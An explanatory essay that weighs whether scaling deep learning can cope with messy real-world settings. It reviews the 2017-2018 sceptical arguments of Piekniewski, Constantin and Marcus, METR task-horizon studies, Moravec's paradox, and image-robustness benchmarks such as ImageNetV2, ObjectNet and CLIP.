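# Can deep learning be scaled to make sense of the messy real world? The claim that its progress is only quantitative

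## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting their parameters, the numbers inside them, step by step to reduce an error measure. It became the leading method in artificial intelligence after about 2012, when it greatly improved object recognition in photographs, and today's chatbots and image generators are built with it. Much of its progress has come from scaling, which means using more parameters, data or computing power while keeping the basic method the same. In 2017 and 2018 several researchers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski, argued that scaling would not be enough. They thought scores on familiar tasks could keep rising without producing a machine that copes with an untidy, changing world.

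### How a network learns, and what scaling adds

Take a network whose job is to tell whether a photograph shows a cup. The photograph enters as a long list of numbers, which record the brightness of each dot. Every unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own parameters, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer (or passes on zero, if the sum is negative). The last layer puts out one number, the estimated probability of a cup. At the start the parameters are random, so the answer is worthless. But the engineers know the right answer, and the software can compute an error, L. Calculus then gives the slope of that error for each parameter θ, that is, how fast L would rise if θ rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step downhill:

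θ_new = θ_old − η × (∂L/∂θ)

Here η is the step size. The software repeats the step over millions of photographs, and no one ever writes down what a cup is. The same loop trains a language model, except that the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the right answer is whatever the writer wrote next.

The network learns everything from its training distribution, meaning the situations its examples came from and how often each occurred. If nearly all the cups in those examples stood on tables, the network learns to use a table as evidence of a cup. Nothing in the formula corrects this until the examples include enough tables without cups.

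Scaling makes the same loop larger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models grew 10,000-fold or more between GPT-2, released in 2019, and 2025. Error falls so smoothly as computing power grows that researchers fit formulas, known as scaling laws, to the decline. But not all recent progress is scaling in this sense. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, improvements come increasingly from post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. Some post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success.

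### Chess and a stranger's kitchen

Chess has fixed rules that fit on a page. Both players see the whole board, nothing moves unless a player moves it, and each game ends in a result that nobody disputes. A program can therefore play itself millions of times and get a correct score for every game.

In a messy environment, objects and events do not come listed in advance, information is partial, others act too, errors can be harmful and success is hard to score. A machine sent to tidy a stranger's kitchen would face all of these problems. It would have no list of the objects there, and it would have to guess what is in the shut cupboards. A half-full glass may be rubbish or somebody's drink, and its owner may come back and move it. A dropped bowl stays broken. The kitchen's owner might not be able to say when the kitchen is tidy.

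Software agents face the same problem without leaving the computer. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) describe an orderly environment in which repeated queries give consistent answers, search results are ranked by relevance, an independent channel can check each answer, and replies arrive within a known time. Ordinary websites break these conditions on purpose, for instance by shuffling results to keep people interested. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability δ, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability δ^k. At δ = 0.9, a six-step purchase from a supplier succeeds only 53% of the time. This calculation is harsh because it leaves out second attempts. Much of a person's competence in a kitchen consists of recovering from mistakes, such as picking up a dropped spoon.

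Messiness also comes in degrees, and Kwa and colleagues, working at the evaluation group METR, tried to measure it. They marked test tasks, mostly in software, for 16 factors such as a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, a novel situation and the lack of automatic scoring. Each extra factor cut the success rate by about 8% below what the task's length would predict. Yet on tasks that took people under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group. A sceptic can fairly reply that success on messy tasks was still low. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* noted that no model at that time passed 30% on the messier half. The average task also had only 3.2 of the 16 factors and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have at least nine, so the parallel trends are evidence only about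 the cleaner half of the scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise describes the test tasks as self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those older METR figures, using tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

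### Three claims that need different evidence

"Deep learning only improves by degrees" can mean several things. It may be a statement about the past, that gains so far have only been better scores on kinds of task that systems could already do to some extent. It may be a forecast that more scaling of the same methods will not yield systems that model the messy world. Or it may be advice to researchers that they need a different approach. The history does not imply the forecast, nor the forecast the advice, though people argue as if they did.

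Even if every gain so far has been a matter of degree, the forecast can still be wrong, because small improvements at each step can make a large difference over a long task. By the formula above, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a hundred-step job about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. The agent goes from useless to fairly dependable without gaining any new kind of competence. Most of the dispute is about whether more data would remove the last errors, which this calculation doesn't settle.

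The forecast could still be right even if the history is wrong and scaling has already produced a qualitative gain, a new kind of competence such as working out unknown rules or coping with situations unlike the training data. For example, a language model might learn an invented card game from a paragraph of instructions. A robot built on the same network might still flood the kitchen by turning a stiff tap too far, because text contains little information about how far such a tap turns before it gives, and ten times as much text would add little more.

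Present failures are poor evidence for the forecast. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recalls a 2013 prediction, since overturned, that computerisation would depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency. However, the example supports defenders of scaling less than it seems to, because Epoch AI gives most of the credit to a switch to learning without labelled examples, rather than to more of the old training method.

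The advice also assumes that some other approach would do better. Ding and Wang accept that computing power alone reaches a limit. They propose rebuilding the environment, as railways did by giving trains their own track, which they think is more tractable than building agents that tolerate any disorder. Researchers can also pursue both scaling and new ideas. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher's essay on routes to superhuman AI, treats larger models and paradigm changes as two of four separate pathways.

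Expert opinion leans towards the sceptics. TechSpot reported a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people in all areas. The Decoder reported that 60% in the same survey expected at least half the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. Such doubts have persisted despite the year's progress. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) described a long-running Stanford study as finding in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits. These opinions show that the sceptics' forecast is respectable, but not that it is true. They also partly concern AGI, which is a different and probably higher bar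 than tidying a kitchen.

### Moravec's paradox

Some tasks that people find easy, above all seeing and moving, have been hard for machines, while some that people find hard have been easy for them. This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who set it out in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the history. In the early 1970s, laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned could keep pace with first-year college students, but even the best robot-control programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, Moravec's own university had built chess computers that ranked among the world's top hundred players, but somebody had to type in the moves. The best robot available for handling the pieces was complex and unreliable.

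His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very well, and we don't notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes nearly all of this. Nobody has tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but researchers aren't interested in such tasks, and leaving them out makes the rest look like a paradox. The essay instead proposes distinguishing closed domains, where the rules are fully specified, from open ones. It also notes that object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made machines good at it.

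The objection about sampling seems right, so Moravec's paradox is not a law. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, still preserves much of the explanation behind it. He expects machines to do well early where evolution has had little time to perfect the human version and where training data are plentiful, so he forecast that software engineering and the abstract parts of research would be automated before plumbing. The gains in coding and mathematics since then fit his account, but they fit the closed-versus-open account equally well, because answers in both fields can be checked automatically. Tasks that are recent in evolution and hard to check, such as scoring philosophical arguments, could distinguish the two accounts. Models' weak results on these tasks slightly favour the closed-versus-open account, but they hardly refute Erdil, because he also gives weight to the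 supply of data.

Moravec's views partly support both sides. He listed neural networks among the fads of the 1980s that gave neat demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems. But he also expected growing computer power to close the gap, and in a later account, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he tied robots' first successes at driving long distances fast to a hundredfold rise in the computing power available to them. He thought that ten trillion operations per second would match a brain. Erdil's estimate is higher, between a hundred trillion and ten thousand trillion, but even that is about what a single H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can do. Since the hardware is now powerful enough, whatever robots still lack must lie largely in the data and the algorithms.

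This is why tasks that require perception and action are the natural test. Almost every adult can tidy a kitchen, so the task is clearly possible, and it is easy to see when a machine fails at it. But if open domains are the real difficulty, the tests should also include open-ended work done on a computer, such as running a shop from a laptop.

### What to ask of each system

One test is whether performance holds under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. For example, a household robot should work in a house it has never entered. The effect of a shift has to be measured, because human intuition about which changes are hard is unreliable. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a set of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but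 the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the question's exact phrase, "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed.

Another test is whether a system still performs well in the long tail, the very many situations that are each rare but together common. If there are ten thousand possible kitchen mishaps, each with a chance of one in 100,000 on any given day, some mishap will happen about one day in ten, and the training examples may contain none of that kind. Failures in such cases are almost invisible in an average score, so the useful evidence comes from running the system for a long time in unselected conditions and counting the serious failures.

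One question is whether a system can learn new rules from little experience, an ability called sample efficiency. A high score after a million practice rounds would not show this. Erdil estimates that current systems use at least as much computing power as a human brain and far more data, and he infers that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks. In tests by Kwa and colleagues, two of the hardest tasks for their length required the model to work out a hidden function while being penalized for every probe.

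One test is whether a deep learning system can predict the results of its own actions. This requires a world model, an internal representation that lets the system predict what will happen next, including the effects of what it does. The system needs p(s′ | s, a), the probability of a new state s′ given the present state s and an action a. Predicting how a film continues is a weaker ability, because the viewer can't affect what happens. Moravec imagined a robot that rehearses cooking beef stroganoff in simulation, finds that its elbow hits a cabinet, and uses the other arm when it cooks the real dish. To do this in an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot would need to know roughly what cupboards contain and how hard to turn a tap.

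Even if the answer to all of these questions is clearly yes, it can be hard to tell how much of the success is due to the network, because networks are rarely deployed alone. A self-driving car may have a detailed map and staff on call. A language model acting as an agent has a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. In the METR tests, most models used a simple harness that executed one command at a time. Because o1 struggled with tools, Kwa and colleagues gave it a different harness, which had the model propose six commands and score each twice, then ran the best one. Part of o1's result is therefore due to the harness. The environment can also contribute to a result, and Ding and Wang want researchers to report its contribution separately from the model's.

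The evidence depends on what counts as "current methods". If only the network counts, a sceptic can credit every success to the map or the search procedure, but if any system containing a network counts, one ends up crediting scaling with other people's engineering. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends specifying the surrounding software and tools whenever one describes what a model can do. Changing one part at a time is better still. If engineers substitute a larger network, trained in the same way, and leave the rest of the system unchanged, any improvement is evidence for scaling. If performance collapses when they remove the map or the remote operator, the network was not handling the messy conditions by itself.

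## The arguments of 2017 and 2018 that scaling would not be enough

By late 2017 deep learning had been the leading method for five years, and some of its practitioners thought it was slowing down. François Chollet, who wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, said in December that vision and speech had reached "diminishing returns territory". Sarah Constantin and Piekniewski, in blog posts, and Marcus, in a paper, turned such doubts into arguments, though not equally good ones. Piekniewski argued mainly from computing power and data, Constantin from logic, and Marcus from what happened when somebody changed a test slightly.

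### Image networks a thousand times larger

AlexNet, a network with about 60 million parameters, began the deep learning boom in 2012 by beating its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), Piekniewski supposed that some networks by then had at least a thousand times as many parameters, but he thought they were not even a hundred times as capable. He also thought that an AlexNet a thousand times bigger would not give qualitatively better results.

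Capability has no unit, so "a thousand times as capable" is hard to test. Accuracy is not a suitable measure, because a network that already names 85% of photographs correctly cannot become even 1.2 times as accurate. Scaling laws usually take the form L = a × C^(−α), where L is the error, C is the computing power, and a and α are fitted constants. If α were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in computing power would halve the error. Piekniewski is right that this is a poor return on so much computing power, but it can still be worthwhile because small cuts in error add up over a long task.

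His evidence for a ceiling was an OpenAI chart of the computing power behind well-known systems. He wrote that the image networks that followed AlexNet levelled off at roughly ten times its computing power, and that image classification had more or less saturated by a hundred times. Yet he also wrote that AlexNet had essentially solved ImageNet. If so, ImageNet left later networks little room to show that they were better, and only harder photographs from outside the collection could show whether they were. The chart is also weak evidence because it records how much computing power researchers chose to use, and they may have had no reason to use more on a test that was nearly solved. These objections do not affect his remark that engineers had to keep redesigning the networks, which means that part of the gain since AlexNet did not come from scaling.

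Piekniewski also argued that extra computing power helps little without roughly ten times more training examples, which only simulated games can supply. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the Google laboratory DeepMind, used enormous computing power largely to generate its own practice games, but no equally good simulator exists for a street or a kitchen.

This premise has held up poorly for text. Piekniewski himself acknowledged that machine translation, which used all the computing power companies could give it, had arguably improved. Translation programs learned from human writing, and much more of it was available. The premise has held up better for robots, since nobody had a comparable stock of recorded actions. Even for text, the shortage may only have been postponed. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (not the Sarah Constantin discussed below) reports that the expert panel of the long-running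 Stanford study credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that it is now running short of new, high-quality data.

Piekniewski's remaining premise is that an image contains far more information than its label, so a network can easily learn spurious relations between the two. AlexNet trained on roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories. Picking one category out of a thousand takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), so all the labels together held about 10 million bits, and training had to set 60 million parameters using those labels. Many different settings will fit the labels equally well, and some will do so by relying on the table in an image instead of the cup.

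The count alone is not enough to support the argument. By the same reasoning, AlexNet should have failed on every new photograph, and it did not. Piekniewski knew this, and wrote that the spurious patterns generalise across many images, which is why the networks seem to understand what they see. If he is right, the networks should score well until the photographs change in character, and then have trouble.

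The argument also concerns labels rather than size. He proposed a system that predicts its entire visual input along with its own action, as in his Predictive Vision Model. A language model is closer to that system than to AlexNet, because it also learns to predict its input. Someone could accept the whole premise and still expect scaling to work if the networks learned by predicting.

### A forecast without a date

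The forecast of an AI winter in Piekniewski's title is much weaker than these premises. An AI winter is a period when interest and funding collapse, as they did at the end of the 1980s. He compared predicting one to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come eventually but impossible to time. Some of his evidence was thin. He counted how often the researcher Andrew Ng posted on Twitter, which fell from 0.80 times a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018. But the rate had also fallen to 0.32 in 2015, just before the peak.

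Five months later, in *AI winter* (Piekniewski, 2018), he reviewed his forecast and argued that hype is a lagging indicator, so sold-out conferences did not count against him. But the forecast had no date and was compatible with a boom, so nothing could prove it wrong. No winter had arrived by November 2026, when the Stanford panel found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, as Ana Maria Constantin reports. The panel also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", which someone still expecting a winter could cite as support.

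The technical claims were easier to refute. It would have been enough for a much larger network of essentially the same design to show a new kind of competence, or for extra computing power to bring worthwhile gains on real-world data, as it did with text.

Piekniewski made some concessions. The October review listed Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare, as unsolved by AI. Within days he added that OpenAI had solved it by rewarding the program for avoiding predictable states. In January 2019 he wrote that a second solution, from Uber's AI laboratory, had settled the matter. He took the OpenAI result as support for his emphasis on prediction. That is partly fair, because the advance came from a new kind of reward and not only from a bigger network.

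By June 2020 Piekniewski was calling machine learning "somewhat scalable", though with severe limits, which is milder than his 2018 heading that deep learning does not scale. He also made the testable claim that a network that has seen only real, furry cats will not recognise a clay cat, or even a sketch of one. He moved from predicting an AI winter to the more useful question of how much a system's mistakes matter. He argued that a system that is right 95% of the time can make money if its errors average out or can be reversed cheaply, and he was building a cashierless shop on that basis. He expected failure where errors are severe and irreversible and the setting keeps producing situations unlike the training data, as he thought was the case for self-driving cars.

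### Percepts and concepts

In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017), Sarah Constantin argued that if human-level AI arrived within a hundred years or so, it would be because of a conceptual breakthrough comparable to the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the error slopes used in training. Larger and slightly modified versions of existing systems, she argued, would not be enough.

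Constantin began with people's ability to reason from statements such as "all men are mortal", which covers men they will never meet. To give such a statement a probability, one must first say what counts as a man. Suppose the raw data are images of 64 by 64 dots, each stored as a list of 4,096 numbers. One can group the lists that lie close together and call the cluster "man". If someone then installs a camera with 128 by 128 dots, each new image is a list of 16,384 numbers, which has no defined distance from any of the old lists. The cluster is useless until someone works out how to translate it, even though the men have not changed. Constantin called a cluster of similar data a percept, and something that survives such a change in the raw data a concept. She thought nobody knew how to build concepts into a learning machine.

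The distinction matters in any messy environment, where the light, the camera and the objects all vary. Her next step is less convincing. She treated a neural network as a restricted version of a Bayesian probability model, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Ordinary training picks only the most likely setting. She argued that because nobody knew how to assign coherent probabilities to statements containing "all" and "there exists" in the general models, nobody knew how to do it in the restricted ones either.

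That doesn't follow, because a restriction can make a problem easier. No general formula using roots solves every fifth-degree equation, but x⁵ = 32 is easy to solve. A commenter, Thomas Colthurst, had told Constantin that a method of calculation called message passing provably works in networks without loops, though not in general Bayesian networks. She acknowledged in the post itself that neural networks might be a restricted domain in which her problem was more tractable, and said she would have to learn more.

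Her standard is also too demanding. People reason about all men without holding coherent probabilities for every statement of that form, so human-level thought cannot require that ability. Networks are also able to express the right answers. Marcus shared her scepticism, but he accepted in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that with infinite data they can represent any finite, deterministic mapping from inputs to outputs. Training may still fail to find the right mapping from the available data.

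Constantin doubted that it would happen "by accident", based on two examples. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, worked because their designers already understood something about images, for instance that natural images are mostly smooth. In biology, larger drug-screening programmes and more molecular data had not reliably led to more successful drugs.

Even if we do not understand concepts, it does not follow that training will not find them. Evolution produced people who have concepts without any understanding of what concepts are. Engineers use training because it often finds things they could not write down themselves. The convolutional example supports her less than it seems to, because the designers built in a few facts about pictures but none about cats. The drug example is weaker still, because a screen shows only whether each compound works, while the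 slopes of the error show which way to move every parameter.

Her doubt still has some merit as a judgement of probability. Evolution worked on animals that acted in the world and died of their mistakes, which is no evidence that training a network to sort photographs would have the same effect. Training reduces a measure of error, and if percepts reduce it far enough, nothing pushes the network to develop concepts. We should therefore expect concepts only if the network can't do the training task well without them. Experiments are needed to find out whether predicting text is such a task.

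She described roughly what would have proved her wrong. A robot would have to learn to move around a room by reinforcement learning and, in doing so, come to represent chairs and tables and derive general claims, such as that dropped objects fall. The same internal representation would also have to keep working when the camera changed and support correct predictions about new objects.

Her forecast about breakthroughs is harder to test. She counted convolutional networks as a minor advance, and thought human-level AI would very probably need more minor advances too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also came out in 2017 and would presumably be minor on her scale. If a transformer reached human level, that would refute her forecast about breakthroughs but not her view that new designs were needed.

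Even if Constantin is right that AGI needs a breakthrough, that might not delay it by much. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* notes that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were mostly spent on scaling up, and that laboratories could now quickly give a new idea enormous computing power. Current systems might also help to find the new idea. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more sceptical position, that existing designs may be unable to reach AGI and also unable to invent the designs that would. This claim goes much further than Constantin's, and her arguments do not support it.

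### Small changes to familiar tests

Marcus conceded more to deep learning than either of the others. He wrote that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. Since data are finite, a network has to generalise, and he distinguished interpolating between known examples from extrapolating beyond them. Networks interpolate well if they have many examples and the test resembles them.

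Marcus's best evidence came from experiments that altered a familiar task. A DeepMind program had learned the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A widely circulated video credited it with realising that tunnelling through the wall was the best tactic. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor of the program, which failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such programs had learned responses to particular situations and had no concept of a wall. He reported a similar result for language. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 systems that answered questions about passages of text, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when they inserted a distracting sentence into the passages.

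These results show that the systems of 2017 were shallower than their scores suggested. They don't show that the fault would persist with more varied training, and by Marcus's own account enough data would remove it. His argument is therefore strongest for the long tail of rare situations in a messy environment, where there can't be enough data.

Marcus also complained that deep learning needs too many examples. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 can say at once whether they have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked any mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. Today's chatbots can learn an invented word this way, so he was wrong about the mechanism. But they can do it only after training on far more text than any person could read, so he still has a point about how much data deep learning needs.

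Marcus also argued that networks have no natural way to represent hierarchy. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", one clause sits inside another, but the networks of the time treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words. He cited experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in which recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, generalised well to slightly different material but failed badly when they had to combine known parts in new ways. The leading language models are no longer recurrent networks, and they handle nested clauses easily. Marcus expected the same weakness in planning and controlling movement, where robots generally failed to apply abstract plans in new surroundings. The models' fluency in language does not show that this problem has been solved.

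Two more of Marcus's ten concerns apply to messy settings. He argued that deep learning does not by itself separate causes from correlations, and that it presumes a largely stable world. A network that watches recordings of a street can learn that umbrellas and wet pavements go together, but to learn that umbrellas don't wet the pavement, it helps to open one on a dry day. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues in its chapter on robots that passive systems typically learn correlations, while those that act can test and revise causal models. On stability, Marcus thought deep learning worked well in speech recognition because the sounds of a language map onto the same limited set of categories every time, but few other things people deal with are so regular.

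Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but supplement it, above all with explicit, symbolic rules. Vicarious's own alternative coped with several of the altered versions of Breakout. Marcus noted, however, that it apparently lacked the DeepMind program's ability to learn many different games, so the explicit structure came with a loss of generality.

Piekniewski, who admired Marcus, doubted that combining deep learning with symbolic rules would produce common sense. He argued that the symbols people can name are only a small part of what is needed. Vision also depends on things we have no everyday words for, such as which object a shadow belongs to, and engineers can neither write rules for these nor label them. Existing hybrids also send information only one way, from perception to the rules. If the perception system reports that two traffic signals facing the same way are in contradictory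 states, a rule can detect the contradiction but can't correct the perception. He granted that hybrids, including self-driving cars and AlphaGo, were the practical choice for many products.

Marcus qualifies his section headings about deep learning with "thus far", so later successes don't show that they were false when he wrote them. His larger claim, that AGI also requires other techniques, would be refuted if a system without symbolic parts reached AGI. This would be hard to judge, because a language model can write a short program and run it, and someone who counts the program as a symbolic part can call almost any modern agent a hybrid. Marcus had already anticipated a wall in 2012, when the boom had barely begun, which counts against his sense of timing but not his reasons.

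### How many researchers agree

The best-known measure of how common such doubts are, the 76% in the AAAI survey, is less precise than it sounds. The question was about "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI, which TechSpot paraphrased as adding computing power and data to current models. The original phrase is vaguer, since some respondents may count reinforcement learning and software tools as "current approaches" and others may not. The question also set no deadline, and an answer of "unlikely" might mean a chance of 2% or of 30%.

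Of the respondents to the AAAI survey, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, for which the report warns of self-selection. If the questions on AGI were also optional, the 76% figure covers only the respondents who chose to answer them. A majority in the survey favored methods that are at least half symbolic, which is close to Marcus's position.

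The companies that build the largest models are probably under-represented in such a sample, and their leaders expressed very different views. Fortune (2025) reported the survey alongside a statement by Sam Altman of OpenAI that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and noted that such predictions help to justify enormous spending. But Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI.

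The Stanford panel's judgement of November 2026 is newer but comes from 12 people, and it is not fully independent of the AAAI report, because Michael Wooldridge chaired the Stanford panel and was also a member of AAAI's. The Stanford panel's reasons differ from most of those given in 2017 and 2018. According to Ana Maria Constantin's summary, the panel thinks good new data are running short and computing power for the leading models costs too much, so it expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Piekniewski had also worried about the supply of data, but a shortage of data and money is a different obstacle from an inability to form concepts, and cheaper training could ease it.

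## Image recognition outside the training photographs

After training on ImageNet's labelled photographs, whose categories include goldfish and payphones, each competing program had to name the main object in photographs it had not seen. A program's top-1 error rate is the share of photographs for which its first answer is wrong, and its top-5 error rate is the share for which the right category is not among its five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their paper on AlexNet, reports error rates of 37.5% (top-1) and 17.0% (top-5) for the network, considerably lower than any earlier program's. By 2018 the best network had a top-5 error rate of 4%, and by some measures it did better than people.

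Those scores did not settle whether machines could see, because the test photographs came from the same sources as the training photographs, largely the photo-sharing site Flickr. People upload pictures they like, and in most of them a chair stands upright on a floor, so a network that relies on the floor to recognize a chair loses no accuracy on the test. A network can also do well on ImageNet without detecting how the parts of an object fit together. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports a top-5 accuracy of 70% for a network that only adds up evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

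### New photographs of the same objects

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, called ImageNetV2, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs from about the same years and hired workers through the same website, with the same instructions, to check the labels. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNetV2, and the best network's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

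The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than the older networks did. They should have lost the most if, as some suspected, researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test photographs. Between AlexNet and the best network, accuracy rose by 26 points on the old photographs and 28 on the new. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old scores by using only the easiest ones. The progress since 2012 was therefore real, but a barely noticeable change in the photographs lowered the best network's accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

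Barbu, Mayo and colleagues made a much bigger change in *ObjectNet*. They had nearly 6,000 people photograph household objects in their own homes. An app displayed a randomly chosen room, camera angle and rotation for each photograph, from four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations, and an animated box showed how to turn the object. This produced 50,000 usable photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

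On those 113 categories, six leading networks released between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Seven people got about 95% right in a preliminary test. Newer networks did better on ObjectNet than older ones, but the gap between their scores on the two datasets did not close. Accuracy differed by 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by 15 between the best and worst rooms and camera angles. Extra training helped only moderately. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of the network ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs per category, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 per category it reached 50%.

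The size of the drop is open to dispute. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, so the networks may have failed to find the right object in a fuller scene rather than failed to recognise it. That can't be the whole explanation, because most ObjectNet objects are near the centre of the picture and largely unobstructed.

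### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the networks recognized objects by shape or by texture. They used software to combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and AlexNet 43%. ResNet-50, a later network with higher accuracy on ImageNet, chose the shape only 22% of the time, so the improvement in accuracy had not made the networks' choices more like people's.

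The researchers then changed the training data but not ResNet-50's design. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. After training on these pictures, the network chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, although it had never trained on distorted images.

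The networks' reliance on texture came mostly from the training photographs, which counts against the view of Barbu and colleagues that larger changes to network design might bring the next big improvement. People fixed the problem by working out which shortcut the network was taking and removing it by hand. They did not do it by scaling, since the repainted set was no larger than the original. This approach is feasible for one known shortcut but not for all the unknown ones in a messy environment.

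### Effective robustness and CLIP

A network that is more accurate on ordinary photographs usually does better on altered ones too, so its raw score on ObjectNet does not show whether it is any less sensitive to the change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore fitted a curve, β, to the results of ordinary ImageNet networks. It predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the original set. Effective robustness, ρ, is how far a network beats that prediction:

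ρ = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on the original set)

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues had already fitted a straight line, β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, where x is a network's accuracy on the original photographs and β(x) is its expected accuracy on the new ones, both in per cent. A network that scores 75% on the original photographs should score about 63% on the new ones. If it scores 66% instead, its effective robustness is the difference, 3 points.

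Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks. Most techniques meant to make networks robust gave no protection against natural changes in the photographs. Only larger and more varied training sets improved robustness on several test sets, and the improvement was small. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million pictures from Google's collection was slightly below zero. Taori and colleagues expected that new algorithms would probably be needed.

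A year later OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web, without category labels. It has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of pairs and computes the similarity s_ij between each picture i and each caption j. Leaving out a scaling factor, the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for picture i is

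p_i = exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)

Training raises the probability the software gives to the right caption for each picture, and to the right picture for each caption. To recognise an object, the software compares a photograph with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a teapot", and picks the most similar phrase, so nobody has to collect labelled photographs of teapots first.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list these top-1 scores for one of OpenAI's CLIP models:

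| Test set | Contents | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original test photographs | 63.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected in the same way | 56.0% |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in random poses and rooms | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions, 200 categories only | 69.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier network got wrong | 31.4% |

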